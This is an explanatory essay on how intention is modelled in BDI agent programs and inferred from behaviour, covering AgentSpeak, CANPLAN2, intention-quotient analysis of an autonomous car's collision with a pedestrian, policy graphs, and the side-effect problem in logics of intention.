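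### Plan libraries and intention stacks

A plan in PRS has a triggering event, a precondition and a body consisting of actions and subgoals. In 1996, Rao condensed the main features of PRS into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak(L). Its plan rules have the form *event : condition ← body*. A courier's library might contain three, with an exclamation mark before each subgoal:

- deliver : parcel_ready ← load; !cross; hand_over
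- cross : bridge_open ← drive_to_bridge; drive_over
- cross : ferry_running ← drive_to_landing; board_ferry

When the event "deliver" occurs and the parcel is ready, the program puts the body of the first plan on a stack. It then loads the van and reaches the subgoal "cross". If it believes that the ferry is running and the bridge isn't open, it places the third plan on top of the first. After finishing the third plan, the program removes it from the stack and returns to the first, whose next step is to hand over the parcel. An agent with several intentions has several stacks, which can run in parallel, wait for a condition or follow a set order.

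The stack is a partial plan of the kind Bratman described. While the program is loading the van, it is committed to crossing but hasn't chosen how. Rao and Georgeff describe such stacks as an efficient way of capturing all the paths in the agent's intention worlds, because the interpreter generates possible sequences of actions from the library only as it needs them. The paths a stack captures therefore depend on the library, and two programs with the same stack have different possible futures if only one of them has a plan for the ferry.

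The programmer also does some of the deliberating in advance. In OASIS, for example, an aircraft could reach its landing time in many ways, but the system's plans included only the trajectories that used the least fuel. Because plans are separate, a programmer can add one without rewriting the others. Rao and Georgeff report that in an air combat simulation, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

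It is less obvious whether such a program satisfies Bratman's asymmetry thesis. Rao and Georgeff derived nine principles from the thesis. Under these principles, an agent's attitudes must be consistent with one another, but she need not believe whatever she intends or intend whatever she believes. Bordini and Moreira (2004) tested AgentSpeak(L) against the principles in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*. They first had to define what it means for an AgentSpeak(L) program to believe, desire or intend something. They based the definitions on the language's operational semantics, the rules that specify each step a program can take, and then checked each principle.

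Storing the attitudes separately lets an agent have one without another. The courier's program can intend to hand over the parcel without storing a belief that it will, and it can believe that the ferry is running without intending to board. But a programmer has to add a check to keep the attitudes consistent. The abstract interpreter has compatibility requirements on every update, but Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that agents in their language, CANPLAN2, adopt goals without checking whether they conflict with existing ones.

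### How programs drop goals

If a barrier blocks the bridge for ten minutes, an AgentSpeak program may drop the whole delivery because it can't take the next step. A program written in CANPLAN, the predecessor of CANPLAN2, may instead keep restarting a subgoal even when there is another way to achieve the larger goal. A CANPLAN2 program abandons a blocked plan only if it has another plan for the same goal that it can act on. If the ferry is running, the courier's program therefore switches to that route, and otherwise it waits at the barrier.

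This requires goals with more content than an event. A CANPLAN2 goal consists of a success condition, a procedure for achieving it and a failure condition. For the courier, these might be "delivered", "deliver" and "cancelled". If the procedure finishes without making the success condition true, the program can try again. The failure condition can cover goals that are no longer needed as well as impossible ones, so it can serve the same purpose as the escape condition in Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment.

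Sardina and Padgham prove that the program drops a goal of this kind only in the following circumstances:

- It believes that the success condition or the failure condition is true.
- A higher goal that this one serves has succeeded or failed.
- The goal is stuck, and the program has another way to achieve a higher goal.
- The goal serves a higher goal for which the program plans ahead, and it can find no solution.

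If the customer cancels, the program drops the crossing along with the delivery it serves, whereas Rao and Georgeff's axioms could make a courier cross with nothing to deliver. But the program may still persist for too long if it always has a plan it can carry out and the plan never works. For example, a courier could ring the bell of an empty house all day unless the programmer had put a limit in the failure condition.

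### Choosing the best revision

CANPLAN2 switches plans when it is stuck, but it doesn't work out which combination of plans would be best. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE* (University of Nottingham), treats this choice as the central problem of intention revision. Leask argues that theories such as Rao and Georgeff's or Shoham's specify rational revision but usually don't lead to a workable program, while agent languages can be run but give only a limited account of rationality.

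GROVE derives the possible sequences of steps from an agent's plans and combines them into interleavings, which are ways of ordering the steps of several plans together. It discards those the agent can't execute and selects the most preferred of the rest. Suppose a courier has two deliveries, each consisting of loading, delivering and driving back. There are 20 ways to interleave the six steps. If her van holds one parcel, only two of these work, and she prefers the one that delivers the urgent parcel first.

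Leask's example is a Mars rover that collects rock samples. On its way to one rock it notices another, and has to check whether it can reach the new rock and has room for it. If the rock turns out to be the tip of a boulder, the rover drops its intention to collect it. If a sample slips into the collection bin by accident, the rover should drop its intention to put it there, since the sample is already in the bin. It should also abandon a rock it has made progress towards collecting if a conflicting alternative is preferable overall.

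Comparing every interleaving takes a lot of computation, since two ten-step plans have 184,756 interleavings and three have more than five trillion. Intentions were supposed to spare a limited agent this sort of calculation, so Leask offers a bounded version that examines a sample of the possible executions, and states conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational one.

### Learned components

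Programmers write the plans of most BDI agents in advance, as Agiollo and Omicini (2025) point out in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. They survey attempts to replace parts of the agent with machine learning and classify them by whether the learned model contributes to beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. For example, a courier's program might use one model to recognise a closed barrier in a camera image and another to choose between the bridge and the ferry.

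These additions affect the stored intention differently. If a model chooses the ferry and the program puts the ferry plan on its stack, anyone can still look up what the agent intends, though perhaps not why the model chose it. If a model produces each action directly, there may be no stack to inspect. Ricci and colleagues use the term eliminativism for the tendency to treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary once the lower-level technology works. Agiollo and Omicini warn against this tendency because they think it weakens the engineering of intelligent systems.

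Their survey also includes agents that run on language models and were not designed as BDI agents. Some of these keep a written description of the world, which Agiollo and Omicini count as a belief base. A written plan could likewise count as a store of intentions, but only if the agent's later steps depend on it.

### Reading an intention from the program

When a program does have such a store, an observer can find out what it intends without guessing from its behaviour. Sardina and Padgham, for example, define a procedure that extracts an agent's current goals from its stored intentions. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, translate AgentSpeak programs for existing model checkers, which search a program's possible runs for one that violates a stated property. The properties are written in a simplified BDI language, so a designer could check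 whether a courier's program ever keeps its intention to take the ferry after the ferry is cancelled.

However, the stored plan is only part of the evidence for an agent's commitment. If the same obstacle blocked the same plan in both systems, AgentSpeak might drop the plan and CANPLAN2 might keep it. If commitment is a disposition to keep an intention, identifying it requires examining the interpreter as well as the stack.

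This method also needs a program that stores intentions. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that a system can satisfy a BDI specification without a separate data structure for each attitude. They recommend separate structures because these help when the system has to communicate with people, and should make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. Without such structures, an observer has to infer intentions from what the system does.

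## Intention read from behaviour

A driving program trained by trial and error usually has no store of plans to inspect, so anyone who asks whether it meant to do something has to judge from what it does. People judge one another this way all the time, and much simpler things too. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all of them described it as a story about characters who chased and fought each other. Some philosophers think such interpretation can be a good guide to what an agent intends. A few go further and hold that an agent's intentions just are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour.

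### The intentional stance and the principle of charity

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The first is to apply physics to its parts. The second is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it can observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program has little choice but to do this, and expects it to take an undefended queen although she has never seen its code.

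For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. On this view, Bratman's traveller intends to fly home on Sunday if that intention best explains why she books a cab and turns down dinner. The intention doesn't have to be a separate item in her head.

Davidson reached a related view by asking how someone could interpret a stranger whose language they don't know. The interpreter can't tell what the stranger's words mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his words mean. To get started, she has to assume that he is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. This is the principle of charity, and it applies to actions too. If the stranger puts a kettle on a cold stove, her first guess should be that he thinks the stove is on, not that he wants cold water. Davidson thought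 charity was unavoidable, because interpreters would have no reason to attribute any attitudes to someone whose behaviour fitted no sensible set of them.

Davidson also held that the desire and belief that explain an action cause it. Behaviour is then evidence of its causes, and an interpreter could explain a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the person. It is harder to see how this could happen on Dennett's view. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table filled in beforehand by its programmers. The intentional stance predicts its replies very well, but it seems wrong to say that the machine thinks. The formal work on reading intention from behaviour also represents an agent as a table of this kind, with an action for every situation.

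### Markov decision processes and policies

Judging how well an intention explains an agent's behaviour requires a model of what else the agent could have done. One such model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. For example, in one state a car might be thirty metres from a crossing, moving at three metres per second, with a pedestrian at the kerb. If the car brakes, its speed may fall by one or two metres per second, and the pedestrian may step into the road or wait. The transition function gives each possible result a probability that depends only on the present state and the action.

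A policy π gives the agent's action in each state. In the simplest case it has no memory, so the agent always does the same thing in the same state, however it got there. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and there is a definite probability P_π(s) that an agent starting in s will sooner or later reach a given set of states. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate this probability. It can also calculate the highest and lowest probabilities, P_max(s) and P_min(s), that any permitted policy could achieve. To find the highest, the program assigns 1 to every state in the set and finds the smallest values that satisfy this equation everywhere else:

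P_max(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · P_max(s′), summing over all s′

The lowest probability comes from the same equation with "min" in place of "max".

The logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* represents chance and choice separately. A Markov decision process (MDP) combines them in one structure, in which a chance outcome follows every action. This makes calculation easier, but it represents a courier's ignorance of whether a bridge is open in the same way as a bridge that opens and shuts at random.

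### An intention as a set of states

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use Markov decision processes (MDPs) to investigate accidents. They expect the law to hold a machine's maker to a higher standard if the machine harms people intentionally than if it does so negligently or by accident. To cover machines that don't store intentions, they need a definition that applies to behaviour. They attribute to Rao and Georgeff the definition of an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed itself to reach. For a car that may have meant to hit a pedestrian, the set contains every state in which the two have collided.

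In the 1995 paper that Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite, Rao and Georgeff instead use "intentions" for the part of a system that represents its currently chosen course of action. In their derivation from decision trees, the intention-accessible worlds are time trees that keep only the best courses of action. They come closest to the new definition in their 1991 paper on deliberation, where they call intentions "plans of action that the agent is committed to achieving". The new definition keeps the commitment but replaces the plan with its outcome.

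Defining an intention by the set of states it aims at leaves out the means the agent has chosen. Suppose the bridge and the ferry are equally likely to get a courier across a river. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, her intention worlds can represent that she has settled on the ferry, but the set of states in which she has delivered the parcel can't. An investigator could test for a second intention, to be on the ferry, but the definition would not represent that she intends to be on the ferry in order to deliver the parcel.

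The definition also leaves out the agent's beliefs. The logic relates what an agent intends to what she thinks possible, whereas the MDP contains only the investigator's probabilities, not the agent's own estimates. The definition omits persistence too, because a set of states has no duration. It therefore gives no condition for dropping an intention, which Rao and Georgeff used to distinguish blind, single-minded and open-minded agents.

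In 2011, before Cano Córdoba and colleagues connected the two formalisms, Gerardo Simari and Simon Parsons worked out a mapping between BDI agents and MDPs in which plans that follow an intention correspond to optimal policies. According to Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the mapping yields a definition much like their own for agents with perfect knowledge, but it holds only for optimal policies. An investigator needs a definition that also works for agents that act suboptimally.

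### Why optimal behaviour is not enough

Suppose an agent knows everything in the MDP and can calculate perfectly. If it intends to reach a set of states, it should follow a policy that gives the highest possible probability of doing so from every state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore say that such an agent shows evidence of intentional behaviour in a state s when

P_π(s) = P_max(s)

In the 2023 paper, an agent that intends an outcome must maximise its probability. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, makes this an "if and only if", a much stronger claim under which an agent with perfect information intends any outcome whose probability its policy maximises. The courier then intends that it be ten o'clock, because every policy brings her to ten o'clock with probability 1, which is the maximum. She also intends to be on both banks at once, because every policy gives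 that a probability of 0, which is the maximum for an impossible outcome. In Rao and Georgeff's account, the courier intends whatever is logically true but can't intend the impossible.

The definition does avoid one result of their logic, that an agent who intends a parcel to be delivered also intends it to be delivered or burnt. Suppose the ferry gives a 0.9 probability of delivery, which is the best the courier can do, while she could burn the parcel with certainty. If she takes the ferry, she maximises the probability that the parcel is delivered, but not the probability that it is delivered or burnt, so she intends only the delivery.

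Real agents rarely follow the best policy even for what they intend. *Towards Responsible AI* gives three reasons:

- Training may have stopped before the agent found the best policy.
- The agent may be balancing several goals.
- It may have learned in an environment slightly different from the investigator's model.

An agent of any of these kinds would fail the exact test, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues measure how close it comes.

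### The intention-quotient and the scope of agency

The intention-quotient places the agent's policy on a scale from the worst permitted policy for reaching the set to the best:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

Suppose a courier has a 0.9 chance of delivering a parcel if she takes the ferry, 0.6 if she takes the bridge, and 0 if she stays at the depot. If she takes the bridge, her quotient is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. She may well intend to deliver the parcel and also be trying to save time.

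The denominator of this fraction is the scope of agency, σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s), which measures how much the agent's choices can affect the probability of the outcome. When the scope is near 0, the outcome is about equally likely whatever the agent does, so a high quotient is weak evidence of intention. Taking the scope into account deals with the oddities of the exact definition, because the scope is 0 for both certain and impossible outcomes.

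An accident involves a sequence of states, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call a trace. The scope of a trace is the plain average of the scopes of its states. Its quotient is a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its scope. Here is a trace of two states, with probabilities invented for illustration:

| | Lowest | Actual | Highest | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
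| Earlier state | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Later state | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The trace has a scope of (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 and a quotient of (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.7, or about 0.71. Multiplying a quotient by its scope cancels the denominator and leaves how far the agent stayed above the minimum. The trace's quotient is therefore how far the agent stayed above the minimum in total, 0.4 + 0.1, divided by how far it could have stayed above it, 0.5 + 0.2.

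In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only if the scope is at least 0.5. They then find evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient is at least 0.75, evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25, and reach no conclusion if it falls in between. The two-state trace is inconclusive because its scope is only 0.35, and its quotient is also just below 0.75.

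*Towards Responsible AI* calls these values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests that the parties agree on them in advance, with stricter ones for a criminal trial than for a civil claim. But legal standards of proof concern how likely an accusation is to be true. A quotient of 0.95 means that the car's policy came within 5 per cent of the most dangerous one permitted, not that there is a 95 per cent probability that the car intended the collision. To estimate the probability of intention, a court would need to know how often cars without the intention drive like that.

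The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding a set of states is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, and that the scope is the same for both. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, a car that shows evidence of not intending to hit a pedestrian therefore also shows evidence of intending to avoid her. BDI logic distinguishes these attitudes, because an agent can lack an intention without having the opposite one. The quotient can represent a driver's indifference only as a value between the two thresholds.

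### The car and the pedestrian

In the case study, a car drives along a slippery street with a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks its view, and the car hits a crossing pedestrian. The MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. It represents the positions of the car and the pedestrian to the nearest metre on a 60-metre street, and the car's speed from 0 to 5 metres per second. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. Braking reduces its speed by one or two metres per second on a dry stretch, but may do nothing on a slippery one. The pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crosswalk and stay out of the car's way. To keep the comparison fair, the permitted policies never stop the car unless a pedestrian is within 15 metres.

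Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as being within five metres along the road *or* across it. Under that definition, a car would collide with a pedestrian fifty metres ahead who was the same distance from the kerb, so the intended word is presumably "and". Even with "and", the definition counts near misses as collisions.

Along the original trace, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope of agency was 0.18. It drove almost as dangerously as it could have, but a safer policy would not have lowered the risk much on that road. The scope of agency was too low to reach a verdict.

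When this happens, the method looks for further evidence in counterfactual scenarios, which resemble the accident but differ in some respect. An expert can propose them by asking what would have happened on a dry road, for example, or a program can generate them by varying chosen features of the MDP. Here the program varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars, and whether the truck was there. It added scenarios five at a time. The last four rows give averages over five runs:

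| Scenarios, including the original | Quotient | Scope | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | not given |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

With 21 scenarios, both figures reached their thresholds, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues concluded there was evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. Most of the extra evidence comes from situations where the car had more control than in the accident. A driver who doesn't brake on ice may be unable to stop, but that wouldn't explain why the same driver would also not brake on a dry road with a clear view.

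The rise in scope is a little puzzling, because the paper describes uniform sampling, which should not produce a steady climb. Going by the reported averages, the mean scope is about 0.36 for the first five added scenarios and about 0.52 for all twenty. The method allows an investigator to favour scenarios with a high scope, which would explain the rise.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then ran the analysis on three drivers that they built as described in the thesis. One heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance, one is reckless and ignores the pedestrian, and one is cautious.

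| Driver | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | none |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The three were almost impossible to tell apart with confidence on the original trace, but a single scenario with a high scope separated them clearly.

The quotients put the drivers in the right order, but the drivers are exaggerated and were written by hand to differ in exactly the respect that the quotient measures. *Towards Responsible AI* accepts that the agreement between design and result only illustrates the method. It says that proper validation would compare the quotients with what people think the drivers intended, and that nobody has done that experiment.

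The reckless driver's score of 0.53 is also hard to interpret. The thesis suggests that a middling quotient can express negligence or recklessness, but its account of suboptimal policies implies that the same score could come from a badly trained driver that intends to hit the pedestrian, or from one that balances hitting her against getting home quickly. A court would want to treat these drivers differently from one that merely paid no attention. Whether a reckless driver intends a collision it foresees is a further question, about side effects.

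### Scenarios that all end in a collision

The study's method admits a counterfactual scenario only if it ends in a collision. This doesn't count against every driver, because the quotient depends on what the driver would do from each state along the way. The collision only has to be reachable through some sequence of actions, even if the driver would not take them. The cautious driver scored 0.14 even though every scenario ended in a collision, because it would often have braked where the car in the scenario drove on. Futures in which the pedestrian escapes also affect the result, since each probability covers everything that could happen next.

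The restriction does limit the range of situations. In the thesis, the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian stay as they were in the accident, and only the surroundings change. Since a collision depends only on positions, every such scenario must end in a collision. The study therefore replays the same approach to the same pedestrian on different road surfaces, with and without the truck. One of the paper's example questions for an expert is what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, but the automatic version used in the study can't generate that scenario.

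Suppose investigators also have a record of another day, when the same program met a pedestrian in the same street and braked. Suppose too that the lowest, actual and highest probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for the accident, and 0, 0.05 and 0.6 for the other day. The accident alone gives a quotient of 0.83, which is above the threshold. The other day gives 0.08, and the average is 0.46, which is inconclusive. The method excludes the other day because nobody was hit.

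This is defensible if the question is whether the car meant to hit this pedestrian, since a driver can be hostile to one person and considerate to everyone else. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues want to know what standard to hold the manufacturer to, so it surely matters whether the program drives at people in general or only in one rare arrangement of positions and speeds. An investigator could drop the restriction without redefining the quotient or the scope, because both are defined for any trace. The thesis extends them to any set of states, such as all those in which a car is near a wall.

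Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a model containing everything relevant to the accident, and that often no such model exists. It needs the agent's policy too, so if the agent is a neural network, someone has to translate its behaviour into a policy for at least the relevant states. Calculating exact probabilities takes a lot of computation in larger models, and estimating them from samples takes less but is less precise. The MDP treats other people as part of the environment, so the method can't find an intention that several agents share. Because the MDP doesn't represent the agent's beliefs, Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only evidence of intentional behaviour, not the intention itself.

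They add that their approach follows the principle of charity, because it explains the agent's behaviour with an external model instead of the agent's own reasoning. They cite Davidson's 1963 paper for the principle, although he developed it in later work on interpretation.

### Commitment along a trace

The 2023 paper does not model reconsideration over time, but it suggests that the quotient can be seen as a measure of how committed an agent is. The thesis goes further and defines commitment along a trace s₁, …, sₙ. It uses a threshold δ_B, usually close to 0, and a higher threshold δ_I for the quotient. The agent is committed to reaching a set of states if there is some point k in the trace such that, for every state sᵢ from k onwards:

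(P_max(sᵢ) > δ_B and P_min(sᵢ) < 1 − δ_B) → ρ(sᵢ) ≥ δ_I

So the quotient must stay high, with two exceptions. If δ_B is 0.05, the agent may give up once even the best policy has at most a 5 per cent chance of success, and may turn to something else once even the worst policy has at least a 95 per cent chance. This restores a version of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, with the investigator's probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs.

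The definition is too easy to satisfy because it requires only that some suitable k exist, and k may be the last state. Every trace under investigation ends in the set of states in question, where P_min is 1. The condition on the left of the arrow is then false, so the formula is true whatever the quotient was before. Even the cautious driver therefore counts as committed to hitting the pedestrian along the trace of the accident. The obvious repair is to require k to come early enough that the agent could still have changed the outcome, but the thesis doesn't specify how early. Even with a suitable k, a policy without memory cannot keep a decision, so it can only go on choosing in the same direction.

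### Policy graphs

The quotient requires a model of the environment and the agent's policy, and an outside investigator may have neither. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, estimate intentions from observation alone. They record an agent's behaviour and describe each situation with a few facts that a person can understand, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". They then count how often each action and each new situation follows a given situation. In the resulting policy graph, the nodes are situations and the edges carry probabilities estimated from these counts.

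Next the observer proposes desires that the agent might have. A desire d consists of a set of situations S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil it there. For an agent that makes soup, the desire to serve might be the situations in which it holds soup and faces the serving hatch, together with the action of handing the soup over. The strength of the corresponding intention in a situation s is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

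I_d(s) = Σ P(p) · P(a_d | last situation of p), summing over all paths p from s to S_d

An algorithm calculates I_d(s) backwards, starting from the situations in S_d and passing probability to the ones that lead there. If I_d(s) reaches a chosen value, called the commitment threshold, the observer attributes the intention. Despite its name, the threshold sets how confident the observer wants to be, not how committed the agent is. Lowering it lets the observer explain more of the agent's behaviour but makes the explanations less reliable.

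Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and make onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and tested desires to start cooking, continue cooking and serve. With a threshold of 0.5, one trained agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91 per cent. Its partner, on the other side of a counter, could not reach the pots or the hatch, so none of these desires applied to it. Its behaviour went unexplained until someone proposed a more suitable desire, such as putting onions on the counter. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time.

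In one run, an agent showed no attributable intention for about eighty steps. It was stuck because its partner hadn't passed it a plate. We might well say that it intended to serve soup the whole time and was waiting, much as Bratman's traveller intends on Friday to fly on Sunday. The graph can't show this intention because a stuck agent has a low probability of success.

I_d(s) corresponds to the actual probability in Cano Córdoba and colleagues' measure, but leaves out the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. This makes it easier to estimate but also easier to misread. Suppose that in some situation the worst policy would lead to soup being served with a probability of 0.8, the agent's with 0.85 and the best with 0.9. Using a policy graph, we would attribute an intention to serve, since 0.85 is well above the threshold. But the intention-quotient is only 0.5,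 and the scope of 0.1 is too small to judge whether the agent intends to serve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found something similar with an agent that chose its actions at random. It fulfilled its attributed intentions with high probability, because the few situations that passed the threshold were ones where random actions tend to succeed anyway. In one kitchen, the agent was in such situations less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and this rarity shows that the high probability is misleading.

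A policy graph can't easily supply the missing bounds. Finding the best and worst policies requires knowing what would happen after actions the agent seldom or never takes, and the observations contain few or no examples of those. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that answering such counterfactual questions would require a causal model of the environment.

Both measures also fail to identify intentions that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose Sinhababu's basketball player shoots from behind the halfway line, with a 0.02 chance of scoring. Anybody watching would say that he was trying to score, but a policy graph with a threshold of 0.5 would attribute no such intention. If the shot is his best option, his quotient would be 1, but the scope of agency would be at most 0.02, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method would be inconclusive.

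## Whether an agent intends the side effects it foresees

A patient has decided to have a tooth filled and is certain it will hurt. She intends the filling, but most people would say she doesn't intend the pain, which is only a side effect. Rao and Georgeff, who credit this case to Cohen and Levesque, use it to test logics of intention.

If a dental patient intended the pain she expects from a filling, it would shape her planning in the way Bratman describes. She would have to leave her painkillers at home, because taking them would conflict with her plan, and if the filling didn't hurt, she would have failed to do something she intended. Instead, she packs a strong painkiller. Rao and Georgeff point out that believing the filling will hurt is enough for her to plan for the pain in this way.

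### Pain as a persistent goal

Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, if a dental patient is certain that her filling will hurt, the pain is one of her goals in their broad sense. Only the requirement that an intention be a persistent goal can then exclude the pain from her intentions. If her dentist tells her about a new anaesthetic that often works, she is no longer sure that the filling will hurt, and she can drop the pain from her goals without having felt it or ruled it out. The pain was therefore never a persistent goal, so she did not intend it.

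Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if such a moment comes. A patient who stays certain until the drill touches her tooth keeps the pain among her goals until she feels it, just as she would if she were committed to it. The traveller who foresaw a crowded cabin had a further excuse because she wasn't going to crowd it herself, whereas the patient brings the pain about by keeping her appointment. It is also odd that a patient's intentions on Monday should depend on whether she hears of the anaesthetic on Tuesday. Two patients could have the same thoughts and wishes on Monday, yet only the one who never hears of it would intend to be hurt.

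### Propositions 1 and 2

Rao and Georgeff wanted a logic in which the patient need not intend the pain, however firm and lasting her belief. They set two requirements. First, an agent who believes that something is inevitable, such as the earth staying round or the sun rising, should not have to adopt it as a goal. Second, an agent who intends one thing and believes that it always brings another should not have to intend the other. Propositions 1 and 2 state that the logic meets these requirements, because each of the following formulas is true in at least one model:

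| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | BEL(φ) ∧ ¬GOAL(φ) | She believes that the earth is round but doesn't have this as a goal |
| Proposition 2 | GOAL(φ) ∧ BEL(inevitable □(φ → γ)) ∧ ¬GOAL(γ) | She has the filling as a goal and believes it always hurts, but doesn't have the pain as a goal |

Both propositions remain true if she inevitably goes on believing these things forever, a case that Cohen and Levesque's logic can't handle. They also remain true when INTEND replaces GOAL.

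To prove them, one builds a suitable model. For some beliefs about options, removing a branch is enough. The patient believes that she could stay at home, and her goal worlds simply lack the branch on which she does. But removing branches can't get rid of the pain, because every branch with a filling also has pain. Rao and Georgeff therefore use the fact that, under strong realism, every belief world must have a goal sub-world but a goal world need not come from any belief world. The same holds between goals and intentions. So the patient can have these worlds:

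| World | Branches | Comes from a belief world? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief world b | a filling with pain; staying at home | – |
| Goal world g₁ and intention world i₁ | a filling with pain | yes, from b |
| Goal world g₂ and intention world i₂ | a filling without pain | no |

In b, a filling always hurts, so she believes that fillings hurt. She gets the filling in both i₁ and i₂, so she intends to get it. The filling doesn't hurt in i₂, so she doesn't intend the pain. She doesn't intend to avoid the pain either, because the filling does hurt in i₁. This seems the right description of someone who puts up with pain to get her tooth fixed.

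### The price of the painless world

The propositions show only that a patient *can* intend the filling without intending the pain. If we delete g₂ and i₂, the model still satisfies strong realism, but the patient then intends the pain too, which might be right for someone who wants it. The logic does not determine which patients should have the painless world, so the modeller has to know already what the patient intends.

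The painless world is also hard to interpret. Rao and Georgeff describe intention worlds as the ones an agent has committed to trying to realise, and the patient is not trying to realise a painless filling that she is sure she can't have. More strangely, under Proposition 1 the patient avoids having the roundness of the earth as a goal only if she has a goal world in which the earth isn't round.

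A more charitable reading is that intention worlds are the ones in which the agent would have done what she intended. A painless filling would completely satisfy the patient's intention, so i₂ is one of her intention worlds whether or not she thinks it possible. On this reading, it seems acceptable to include worlds she thinks impossible, because she doesn't aim at them. They only show which features of the expected future her intention doesn't require.

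However, the same device also allows the patient not to intend the necessary means to her goal. She is as certain that the dentist will have to drill as she is that it will hurt. By Proposition 2 she need not intend the drilling either, since she can have an intention world in which her tooth gets filled without it. But the drilling is a means to the filling, and Bratman requires an agent to intend the means she believes necessary. The logic contains only her belief that one thing always accompanies another, which has the same form for a means as for a side effect. A designer who wants the patient to intend the drilling has to add it explicitly to all her intention worlds.

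Rao and Georgeff's account of deliberation doesn't explain where the painless world would come from either. Their decision trees produce only intention worlds that are part of some belief world, so the patient would intend the pain after all.

### The trade-off with the asymmetry thesis

Rao and Georgeff compared the two logics in 1991 and concluded that their own solves all the side-effect problems but is weaker than Cohen and Levesque's on Bratman's asymmetry thesis. The patient's case helps explain this result.

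In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every future the patient chooses is one she believes possible. As the thesis requires, this stops her from choosing to have the filling while believing that she won't have it. But it also means that if she believes the filling will hurt, she chooses the pain along with the filling.

Rao and Georgeff's logic allows a dental patient to intend to have a filling without intending the pain she foresees. But it requires her only to believe that the filling is an option, so it also allows her to intend to go while believing that she will lose her nerve and stay at home, as she did the last three times.

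A logic can avoid this trade-off if the two sets of worlds overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose, in linear time, that the patient's chosen futures include one with a painful filling, which she thinks possible, and one with a painless filling, which she doesn't. She can't be certain that she won't get the filling, because she thinks the first future possible, and the pain isn't one of her goals, because the second future lacks it. Rao and Georgeff propose to combine the ideas behind both logics in a similar way.

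But no such combination removes the world she thinks impossible. If intending something means that it is true in every intention world, a patient who intends the filling but not the pain must have an intention world with a filling and no pain, even though she is certain that there is no such future. A stored plan avoids the problem because it can include "get the tooth filled" and "let the dentist drill" without including "get hurt". An observer who can't read the plan needs another way to tell which outcomes belong in it.

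### Equal scores for the filling and the pain

Suppose that keeping the appointment gives the patient a 0.9 probability of getting the filling, because the dentist sometimes cancels, and that staying at home gives 0. It hurts if and only if she gets the filling. She keeps the appointment. The intention-quotient that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use compares her probability of reaching an outcome with the lowest and highest that any policy allows:

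| Outcome | Lowest | Actual | Highest | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pain | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

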